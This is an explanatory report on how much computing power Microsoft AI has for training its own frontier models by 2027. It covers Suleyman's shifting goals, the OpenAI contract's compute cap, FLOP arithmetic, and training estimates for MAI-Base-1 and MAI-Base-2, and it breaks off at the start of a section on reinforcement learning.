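# Microsoft's computing power for training its own frontier AI models by 2027

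## What Microsoft set out to do and how training compute is measured

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the Microsoft division that trains the company's own artificial intelligence models. In early April 2026, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Financial Times that Microsoft was "not able to build models in the very largest scale yet", but that more computing power was coming and would change that "later this year" (*Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*). He also told Bloomberg that by 2027 "the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art" in models for text, images and audio (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026).

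The obstacle he described was computing power, or "compute." To train a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, a company runs many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Microsoft owns a great many of these chips, but it also rents them to others. The Financial Times pointed out that Microsoft has to divide its data centers among its own AI work, customers such as OpenAI, and its ordinary business software. The size of Microsoft's data centers is therefore a poor guide to what MAI can train, and much of the uncertainty about 2027 is about how large a share MAI will get.

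Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014, and later ran the startup Inflection. Microsoft hired him and much of the Inflection team in 2024 to launch its AI division, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. For two years he also ran the consumer side of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave Copilot to someone else and left Suleyman in charge of the models. Microsoft published both men's staff memos from that day as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. In his memo, Suleyman wrote that MAI had its "frontier scale compute roadmap locked" and would deliver world-class models over the next five years. He gave no chip counts or interim dates, so nobody outside the company can check the roadmap directly.

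### How the goal has changed

Suleyman has reworded the goal every few months since 2025, and the different versions would take quite different things to meet.

In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was "to really play a very tight second" (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*). He said it was cheaper to build models "three or six months behind" the leaders, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the meantime. He also called it "mission-critical" that Microsoft be able to do AI on its own in the long term, but he gave no date. A contract with OpenAI limited how large a model Microsoft could train at the time, so it's hard to tell how much of this was strategy and how much was necessity. A model about as good as the best one of half a year earlier would meet this version of the goal, which doesn't imply any particular amount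 of computing.

By September 2025 MAI had released its first in-house models, one of them trained on 15,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Suleyman told a staff meeting that this was "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things". Tom Warren of The Verge, in *Microsoft is making ‘significant investments’ in training its own AI models*, understood Suleyman to want models comparable to those of Meta, Google and xAI, on clusters "six to ten times larger in size". This version of the goal is the easiest to check because it is a number of chips. MAI would need 90,000 to 150,000 H100s (six to ten times 15,000), or fewer newer chips with the same total speed, and would have to be able to use them together.

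In November 2025, after Microsoft and OpenAI had renegotiated their contract, Suleyman set up a Superintelligence Team inside MAI. He told Fortune (2025) that the team needed large investments in chips but declined to say how many it had. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* reports that in another Financial Times interview, early in 2026, he said Microsoft must build its own frontier models with "gigawatt scale compute". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and would power far more chips than the cluster he had described in September contained.

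In April 2026, Microsoft then made two statements that need to be tested separately. It told the Financial Times that by the end of 2026 it should have enough chips to attempt a training run as large as anyone's. It told Bloomberg that it aimed to have a finished model that matches the best available by 2027. A lab could conceivably build such a model with less computing power than its rivals, or fail to build one with more. "By 2027" is also imprecise. Bloomberg's reporter paraphrased it as "by next year", and a generous reading gives Microsoft until the end of December 2027.

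Suleyman also told Bloomberg that "We must deliver the absolute frontier," which seems to rule out playing a tight second. But in the same week he told Reed Albergotti of Semafor that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", since Microsoft gets to use preview versions of the best models in its own development. In *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, Albergotti (2026) saw "a generous serving of cope" in this. Suleyman gave the Financial Times a longer timetable, with self-sufficiency "over the next two or three years" and the state of the art "over the next few years". The deadline he set that week therefore ranges from 2027 to about 2029, depending on the interview. In June, when MAI released seven new models, he told Semafor that they were "neck and neck" with the state of the art of a few months earlier, which more or less matches the plan of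 April 2025.

Suleyman gave the most recent wording on 7 December 2026, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. He said Microsoft was "like two months behind, maybe three months behind the absolute frontier", and deliberately so, because of the cost of being there (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). He explained his reasoning further to Business Insider after the event, and two Chinese reports relay parts of it. *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026), from the financial news agency 财联社, reports his argument that it is not worthwhile for Microsoft to use huge amounts of computing on the experiments that keep a lab in the lead. Customers can already get the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic through Microsoft. MAI would still go on training larger and larger models because "scaling is working", a phrase quoted in English in 凤凰网's *微软AI掌门苏莱曼：自研模型落后前沿两三个月是刻意为之，因跑在最前面太贵*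 (2026). The same article reports that Nadella made a similar point in November, saying that three to six months behind is a good place to be as long as Microsoft gets there with 5 to 20 percent of its rivals' computing.

According to some coverage of the December event, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would train models with 1,000 times as much computing as today. In Lichtenberg's account, he said only that runs of that size are "baked into the system", which sounds like a forecast for the whole field.

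The December wording drops "the absolute frontier" as a goal, which looks like a retreat from April, but it reduces the computing Microsoft needs by less than one might expect. In June 2026 Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, predicted that the compute behind frontier models would grow a thousandfold over three years, or tenfold a year. At that rate, frontier compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months and 1.8 in three. A lab that trailed by two or three months only because it had fewer chips would still need about 55 to 70 percent of the leader's computing for its largest run. By the same arithmetic, Nadella's 5 to 20 percent would leave Microsoft roughly 8 to 16 months behind. The two men's figures can both be right if MAI's methods are much more efficient than its rivals', or if Nadella was counting all of a leading lab's experiments as well as the final run.

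### Counting operations

Suleyman explained the units in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, an essay of 8 April 2026, by describing a room full of people with calculators. Each press of the equals key represents one FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The people represent the circuits of a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a type of chip that was first designed for video games and performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's current systems hold 72 GPUs in one rack, a cabinet whose chips are connected by links so fast that the whole rack behaves much like a single machine. A cluster is many racks on a shared network, all able to work on one training run.

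The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of FLOP. According to Suleyman, this total grew from about 10^14 for early deep learning models in 2010 to more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for the largest models of 2025. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the capital S in "FLOPS" usually means "per second". A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand times that.

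All these operations adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The first stage, and usually the largest, is pre-training, in which the model processes a huge amount of text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not yet reason at length or follow instructions well. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and the software adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference. Inference uses much the same chips as training, so a GPU that is serving Copilot users can't be used for MAI's training at the same time.

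Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters to process each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's reasoning model, which has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for any given token. In many of its layers, a small router sends each token to 8 of 512 groups of parameters, known as experts. The 35 billion parameters in use, called active parameters, largely determine how much computation training takes. The total mostly determines how much memory the model needs.

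This leads to a rule of thumb that is good enough for most purposes:

pre-training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training requires per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. The omitted part was about 2 percent of the total for one recent model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), though the share grows with very long texts.

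Pre-training a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOPS, could in theory do this in three and a half days.

In practice the run would take much longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilization is the useful FLOP per second as a share of the chips' peak, and at 30 percent utilization the hypothetical run takes nearly 12 days. Real values can be lower. The Beam team measured 21 percent in steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and slow warm-ups after restarts pulled the average down to 18 percent. A related measure, goodput, is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, so crashes and slowdowns lower it.

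The rule of thumb covers only pre-training. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from outside, because the model has to generate attempts before it learns from them, and labs seldom publish how many tokens those attempts contain. Generating them is inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The rule also leaves out the experiments that come before a big run. MAI, for example, tests design changes on a "ladder" of smaller models before adopting them. Such experiments are part of what Suleyman meant in December by the cost of the frontier, and estimates of a single run don't include them.

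### How fast the chips are

Converting a number of chips into FLOP requires knowing their peak speed. Published speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of two or more, for two main reasons.

One is sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips skip half of the multiplications if the numbers follow a pattern with zeros in fixed places. Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed, but ordinary training doesn't use sparsity. In its H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. Half of that is the 989 in Suleyman's essay. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOPS, which is 5 per GPU with sparsity and 2.5 without. It lists the same 360 for the newer GB300 rack and states in a footnote that such figures assume sparsity.

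The other reason is precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. The chip calculates faster with fewer digits. Suleyman writes that everyone on Earth, pressing equals once a second, would need about 22 days to match one second of work by a single GB300. That comes to around 15 petaFLOPS, the chip's 4-bit speed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Matching one second of its 16-bit work would take under four days. Labs also train partly in 8-bit formats, which can double the peak speed, but training runs are usually compared using 16-bit speed.

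Suleyman's essay also has a figure of 2,250 teraFLOPS for the B200, and it would be natural to use it for the GB200, which contains the same generation of GPU. Nvidia's own numbers come out 11 percent higher. The versions in the 72-GPU racks have a higher speed rating than those in ordinary servers. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, likewise lists 2,500 teraFLOPS without sparsity for the GB300. All later calculations use these values:

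| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed without sparsity (teraFLOPS) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 2.5 |

A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by that of an H100, which allows clusters of different ages to be added together. "Per GPU" matters because Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, so a count of modules would be half the count of GPUs. At these speeds, the cluster mentioned at the September 2025 staff meeting, 90,000 to 150,000 H100s, is equivalent to about 36,000 to 59,000 GB200s, or roughly 500 to 820 racks.

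### Three measures of scale

News reports use "scale" for three different quantities, and a company can be far ahead on one of them and behind on another.

The size of the largest single training run, in total FLOP, is the only one of these measures that reflects what a lab has actually done. It is also the slowest to become public, because outsiders learn of a run months after it ends, when the lab releases the model. Even then, they often have to estimate the number of tokens or chips. MAI has been more open than most labs and published the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the approximate number of GPUs for the base model of MAI-Thinking-1.

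The largest connected site, by contrast, limits how large a training run a company could attempt. Its size is measured in GPUs or electric power. Suleyman puts a 72-GPU rack at 120 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would run about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 GPUs. A real site of that size holds fewer, since cooling and other equipment also need power. A run's compute is the number of GPUs multiplied by their peak speed, the utilization and the length of the run in seconds. The cluster of the September 2025 meeting, running for 90 days at 30 percent utilization, would deliver 2 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suleyman puts the largest models of 2025 at "over 10^26", which is a lower figure, but the largest runs may have exceeded it by a good margin. A site can also provide much less training compute than its maximum if a tenant has rented half of it or if it is used mostly for inference.

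Another measure is all the computing a company controls, usually expressed in dollars, gigawatts or total chips. Microsoft is very large by this measure. *Microsoft’s AI chief doesn’t believe in trickle-down economics* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company expects capital spending of about $175 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. But that money buys chips in many places for many users, including OpenAI. CNBC noted in April 2025 that Microsoft owned large numbers of Nvidia GPUs but was not using them to develop state-of-the-art models. An increase in the company's spending could go entirely toward serving paying customers, without adding any GPUs to MAI's largest cluster.

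## How the OpenAI contract limited Microsoft's own models

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own, so it had little reason to give MAI a very large cluster. AGI has no agreed definition, but OpenAI uses the term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) in December that under Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 agreements, OpenAI was to build AGI, and Microsoft was to provide the chips and data centers in return for a license to the models. OpenAI presumably wanted a restriction because a partner with access to OpenAI's technology and far more chips could otherwise have used OpenAI's methods to train a larger model.

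The ban was supposed to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's June 2025 article *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The article also says that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if it decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". Under this test, Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if the board judged OpenAI's AI capable of earning the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, which for Microsoft meant $92 billion at the time. Under these terms, Microsoft could lose OpenAI's technology when it became most valuable, and had no right to build a replacement until 2030.

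### The cap on model size

*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from training models beyond a certain computing threshold. Suleyman told the reporters that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

Their explanation of the threshold confuses a speed with a total. They say it was measured in FLOPS, which they define as the calculations a model performs per second, but then call this a rough approximation of the cumulative computing used in training. A cap on model size only makes sense as a cap on total computing, because a slow cluster can train the same model as a fast one if it runs for longer.

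MAI used 15,000 H100s for one of its first models. At an assumed 30 percent utilization, a cluster of that size performs about 4.5 × 10^18 useful operations per second, which adds up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after 30 days and 3.5 × 10^25 after 90 days. A limit on speed would be the same for both runs, although the longer one could produce a much more capable model.

Under a cap on total FLOP, Microsoft could still buy as many chips as it liked and keep filling data centers for OpenAI and other customers. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so Microsoft could have doubled a model's active parameters and halved its tokens without exceeding the cap. It could also have found more efficient methods and trained a better model with the same compute. But the leading labs were increasing their training compute quickly, so a fixed cap would have left Microsoft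 further behind each year.

The exact cap does not seem to be public. Goldman and Kahn don't give it, and the companies left it out of their announcements. It may be in a less accessible document, such as an exhibit from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. If Microsoft kept to the contract, the cap was at least as high as the largest run MAI completed before October 2025.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

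OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 in a joint text, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. They amended it on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) listed the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. The main terms of the two versions are compared below (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business).

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
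|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to pursue AGI | None, reportedly until 2030 | Yes, alone or with partners | No change announced |
| Limit on training compute | Cap on model size, in total FLOP | Thresholds only for AGI work that uses OpenAI's intellectual property | No change announced |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Exclusive until AGI, with the contract ending in 2030 | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
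| OpenAI's use of other clouds | Microsoft had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to $250 billion of additional Azure services | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud; Microsoft stays its primary cloud partner |

The important change for MAI came in October, when Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft got this right in exchange for letting OpenAI buy computing elsewhere, which OpenAI needed because it wanted more data centers than Microsoft was willing to build for it. The agreement let MAI train larger models, but it also committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's future computing, which could leave less for MAI.

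A narrower limit on compute survived. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds. The companies describe these only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", where "today" means October 2025. It is unclear whether the thresholds count the FLOP in a training run or the chips in a cluster. If frontier compute grows tenfold a year, as Suleyman predicts, a threshold ten times the size of the largest run in October 2025 would be no larger than the leading runs a year later. By 2027 it could be a real constraint on a lab that was subject to it.

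MAI probably isn't using OpenAI's intellectual property to build its models. In June 2026, Suleyman wrote that MAI had trained its flagship reasoning model from the ground up and without distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. But MAI could still have used other intellectual property covered by the October agreement, which includes OpenAI's model architectures, its code for fine-tuning and inference, and its data center hardware and software.

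The October terms held for six months. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners early in 2026, it and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the terms had not changed. Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly negotiated the April amendment in person over a few weeks in the spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the amendment removed the AGI clause, so Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 however far OpenAI's technology advances.

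Neither company mentioned the compute thresholds in April. Under the October agreement, the thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI and a panel of independent experts verified the claim. Now that the AGI clause is gone, it is unclear whether the thresholds were dropped too or remain in force with no obvious end.

The April changes also affect how much Microsoft needs its own models. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20 percent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, which makes those sales more profitable and weakens the financial case for replacing the models. But rival clouds can now sell them too, so Microsoft has more reason to want models that only it can offer.

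### The MAI Superintelligence Team

Nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. He leads it, and its chief scientist is Karén Simonyan, who came with him from Inflection. Goldman and Kahn report that Microsoft had also recruited researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) sets out the team's purpose. Suleyman defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance, whereas AGI would only match it. The "humanist" version is meant to stay under human control, with limits on its autonomy, and to work on particular problems, such as a personal AI companion, medical diagnosis and clean energy. He also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not release a superintelligent system until the company was confident it could control it.

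Suleyman wrote in November that such systems would "tend towards the domain specific". The 2027 goal he gave Bloomberg Law five months later is much more general. It's also more expensive, since a system that only has to diagnose patients can be much smaller than one that has to compete with the best general models.

The only hardware news in the November post was that MAI's "next-generation GB200 cluster" was already running. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025) adds that Microsoft was building clusters of the newer GB300 chips, but doesn't say how much of that was for MAI. Suleyman told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models, or between late 2026 and late 2027.

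### How much the contract explains

Suleyman presents the contract as the main thing that held Microsoft back. In June 2026 he told VentureBeat that the company had been "set free" from OpenAI (*Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI*, 2026, a copy of the article on nextgengadgetsai). He gave a fuller account that month on The Verge's podcast Decoder, saying that he had been assembling the team and building "clusters of sufficient scale to train frontier models" since October (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*).

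The cap is a plausible explanation for the late start. It would have hurt MAI even if no training run came near it. Microsoft's executives had to divide chips between MAI and paying customers, and MAI would have struggled to justify 100,000 GPUs if the contract barred it from training models that need that many.

But Microsoft signed the contract voluntarily and could ask to change it. Suleyman told the Decoder podcast that the company decided in early 2025 to build frontier models, and that this decision informed the negotiations that ended in October. So for most of the time the ban was in force, Microsoft doesn't seem to have badly wanted to build such models, since it had OpenAI's and building its own would have meant paying for the same thing twice.

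MAI had also released its first models under the old terms, and when Bloomberg asked Suleyman how much he could have done without the new deal, he answered "a lot". Microsoft could not have ordered, installed and tested its large GB200 cluster in nine days, so it must have been preparing it while the cap was still in force.

Microsoft also faced obstacles that a higher cap would not have removed. The Decoder reported in June 2025 that Suleyman struggled early on to replicate OpenAI's models. He reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required, and raised the matter with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering.

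Another constraint was the shortage of computing that Suleyman described in April 2026, five months after the OpenAI contract stopped limiting Microsoft's own models. Microsoft had still not released a language model that could compete with those of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI in coding and text generation, the Financial Times noted. Suleyman said that MAI was competing in "the mid-class range", which he called "optimal" for balancing cost, performance and large-scale use, according to telecomlive. If he meant that, MAI's models were mid-sized partly by choice.

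The shortage could still be a delayed effect of the contract, since a large cluster takes much longer than five months to plan and build. But by the end of 2027, the cap will have been gone for more than two years. If MAI still lacks chips then, it will be because Microsoft chose to use them for something else or not to buy them.

How much the cap mattered before October 2025 depends mostly on its level, which is missing. At 30 percent utilization, MAI's 15,000 H100s would have reached 10^25 FLOP in about 26 days, so if the cap was set there, Suleyman would be right that the contract was holding him back. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 260 days, so with a cap that high, a shortage of chips would have limited MAI long before the contract did.

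## How much computing Microsoft's own models have taken

The largest training run Microsoft has described is MAI's pre-training of MAI-Base-2 in August and September 2026, which took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP that Suleyman says the largest models of 2025 exceeded. The previous run, for MAI-Base-1, took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft published too little about MAI's first language model, released in August 2025, for outsiders to calculate the total.

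### MAI-1-preview

MAI opened this first model, MAI-1-preview, to public testing in late August 2025. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that it ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a website for comparing models, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft disclosed little about the hardware beyond the number of H100s. It also did not publish the number of parameters or training tokens, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

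Estimating the training compute with the rule of thumb (6 × active parameters × tokens) requires both of those numbers. Estimating it from the chips would require the length of the run, which Microsoft didn't publish either.

It isn't clear whether MAI-1-preview took less computing than its successor. To match the main pre-training of MAI-Base-1, 15,000 H100s would have needed about 16 days at 30 percent utilization, or 24 days at 20 percent. A run of that length would be ordinary. Çelebi also mentions a cluster of GB200s, without giving its size, whereas systems-analysis.ru lists only the H100s. If GB200s also contributed, the figure of 15,000 H100s understates the hardware used. Any claim that MAI's training has grown by some factor since August 2025 can therefore only be about chips, not total computing.

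### MAI-Base-1

MAI-Base-1 is the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model of June 2026, and here the technical report supplies every number the rule needs. Microsoft AI gives the exact count of active parameters as 34.7 billion and the main pre-training data as 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

MAI followed pre-training with two shorter stages, which it calls mid-training. They use the same method, but with more science, math and code, and with longer texts. The first stage used 3.4 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, and the second used 150 billion in sequences of up to 262,144. Together they add 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 7.0 × 10^24.

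MAI-Base-1's published design is detailed enough to estimate the work the rule leaves out, which is mostly attention, the process of relating each token to earlier ones. In five of every six layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, which takes little computation. In the sixth, it covers the whole text. For the 16,384-token stretches of the main run, the omitted work is about 8 percent of what the rule counts. It rises to about 27 percent in the first mid-training stage and roughly 100 percent in the second, if a single long document fills each stretch. Because the long stretches contain few of the tokens, including the omitted work raises the total only to about 7.7 × 10^24. The increase would be smaller with shorter documents.

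The hardware figures are consistent with this estimate. Microsoft AI reports 90 percent goodput for the run and 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours are the other 10 percent, the run took 510 hours, or about 21 days, of which 459 hours were productive. In that time, 8,192 GB200s at peak 16-bit speed would perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP from the rule is 18.5 percent of that, or 20 percent after increasing the FLOP count by 8 percent for attention. Microsoft AI measured utilization of about 20 percent, also counting attention.

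Both leave out some operations that the chips performed. To save memory, MAI's software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. MAI follows the normal convention of not counting the repeats as useful work, since they don't improve the model.

The technical report compares MAI-Base-1 with an earlier MAI model that has 23 billion active parameters and was also trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training the earlier model took 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds as much as the main run of MAI-Base-1. Its size and number of layers match a version that MAI developed when it moved from 4,096 to 8,192 GB200s, so MAI probably trained it on 8,192.

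### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and MAI trained it on 16,000 GB200s for 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. With 50 trillion tokens of training data, the rule gives:

6 × (80 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.8 times as much computing as the main run of MAI-Base-1 took. Active parameters grew by a factor of 2.3 and tokens by a factor of 1.7. MAI had also found more efficient methods, and it chose to use part of the savings for a bigger model.

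The run used 16,000 chips for 38 days, or 14.6 million GPU-hours, compared with about 4.2 million for MAI-Base-1. At a peak of 2,500 teraFLOPS each, the chips could have performed 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the run achieved about 18 percent of the peak. Utilization would be 20 percent if measured against the B200's 2,250 teraFLOPS, but MAI uses 2,500 when it calculates its own utilization.

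This 18 percent covers the full 38 days, including any interruptions, and leaves out the computation for attention. The same calculation over all 510 hours gives about 17 percent for MAI-Base-1. MAI therefore doubled the number of chips without losing efficiency, which isn't automatic, because more chips mean more data to exchange and more breakdowns. Le Monde Informatique reports a bigger improvement, from 24 to 35 percent, but only for the expert layers. The rest of the model and the time spent on communication and restarts evidently lower the average considerably.

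The hardware also limits the plausible range for the token count. If MAI had used 100 trillion tokens, the whole run would have averaged 37 percent of peak, more than the improved expert layers reach by themselves. With 25 trillion, it would have averaged 9 percent, about half of what MAI achieved on the previous model. Neither seems likely. But 40 or 60 trillion tokens would also give a plausible average, so the hardware can't be used to confirm the total to better than about 20 or 30 percent.

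### What number precision changes

Numerical precision affects how busy the chips appear to be, but it doesn't change the totals above, because 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications count the same under the rule.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 with a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. It used 8 bits for most of the arithmetic that makes predictions and carries errors back through the layers, and 16 bits for calculating the changes to the parameters. The chips run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and about two-thirds of the operations were 8-bit, so the maximum speed was about 3,750 teraFLOPS per chip rather than 2,500. MAI's 20 percent of the lower figure is about 13 percent of the higher one.

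That sounds worse than it is, since nobody gets the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* describes training Meta's Llama 4 Scout on a GB200 cluster with much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Training ran 30 percent faster than in 16 bits, and the theoretical maximum for that setup was only 37 percent, because the remaining operations stayed in 16 bits and communication takes time in any format.

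An estimate of a run's compute based on its chips, without parameter or token counts, can be wrong if it uses the peak speed for the wrong precision. MAI's 20 percent is a share of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying it by the 8-bit peak would give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for MAI-Base-2, twice the correct figure. Using a peak speed that assumes sparsity would double the estimate again.

### How the runs and clusters have grown

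The table collects the published runs, together with the earlier 23-billion-parameter model.

| | MAI-1-preview | Earlier 23-billion model | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | Not released | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Active parameters | Not published | 23 billion | 34.7 billion | 80 billion |
| Tokens | Not published | 30 trillion | 33.55 trillion | 50 trillion |
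| Chips | About 15,000 H100s | Probably 8,192 GB200s | 8,192 GB200s | 16,000 GB200s |
| H100-equivalents | 15,000 | Probably 21,000 | 21,000 | 40,000 |
| Length | Not published | Not published | About 21 days, plus mid-training | 38 days |
| GPU-hours | Unknown | Unknown | 4.2 million, plus mid-training | 14.6 million |
| Training FLOP by the rule of thumb | Cannot be calculated | 4.1 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

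In September 2025, Suleyman wanted clusters six to ten times the size of the one with 15,000 H100s. A year later, MAI was training on the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, 2.7 times as many. It would need 2.2 times as many chips as it used for MAI-Base-2 to reach the low end of the plan, and 3.7 times as many to reach the high end. MAI may well have had more chips than it used, since other teams and other stages of training need them at the same time, but no run it has described comes close to the planned size.

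At MAI-Base-2's measured efficiency of 18 percent, the planned cluster would deliver 1.3 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, down from 2 to 3.5 × 10^26 at 30 percent. Even the reduced amount is five to nine times the computing used to train MAI-Base-2.

MAI-Base-2 took only about 24 percent of 10^26, and MAI-Base-1 about 7 percent. All the pre-training in the table adds up to only 3.5 × 10^25, excluding MAI-1-preview, for which the amount is unknown. Suleyman's figure is also a minimum, for models from the year before MAI-Base-2. In October he told Microsoft employees that MAI-Base-2 had taken a quarter of the computing OpenAI used for the base model behind GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). If he was counting the same way, OpenAI's run also took about 10^26.

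The cluster that trained MAI-Base-2 could in principle have done a run of that size, but at the same speed it would have taken about 158 days instead of 38. Labs avoid runs that long because methods and chips keep improving, so a model that takes five months to pre-train is partly out of date when it's finished. At MAI's current efficiency, doing 10^26 FLOP in six weeks would take around 60,000 GB200s.

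MAI's training compute looks better for its growth rate than for its absolute amount. Suleyman told Microsoft's developer conference in June that the compute for frontier models had increased a trillionfold in 15 years, according to the transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). That is a factor of 6.3 a year, a pace at which the 3.8-fold increase from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2 would take about nine months. If MAI trained MAI-Base-1 in December 2025 or later, its compute has grown at least as fast as the field's did historically. However, two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a lab that only matches its rivals' growth rate stays behind by the same proportion.

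MAI was probably held back more by the difficulty of getting 16,000 connected GPUs to itself for 38 days than by the cost of a single run. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a small AI lab that sizes its runs by the same rule of thumb, puts the cost of a run of around 10^24 FLOP on GB200s at about $4 million. At that price, pre-training MAI-Base-2 would have cost around $100 million, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026.

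### Computing outside pre-training

The totals so far exclude reinforcement learning, which turned MAI-Base-1 into a model that can reason. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the base model: one for math, science and programming contests, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft AI then trained a single model on their output and finished with another short round of reinforcement learning.

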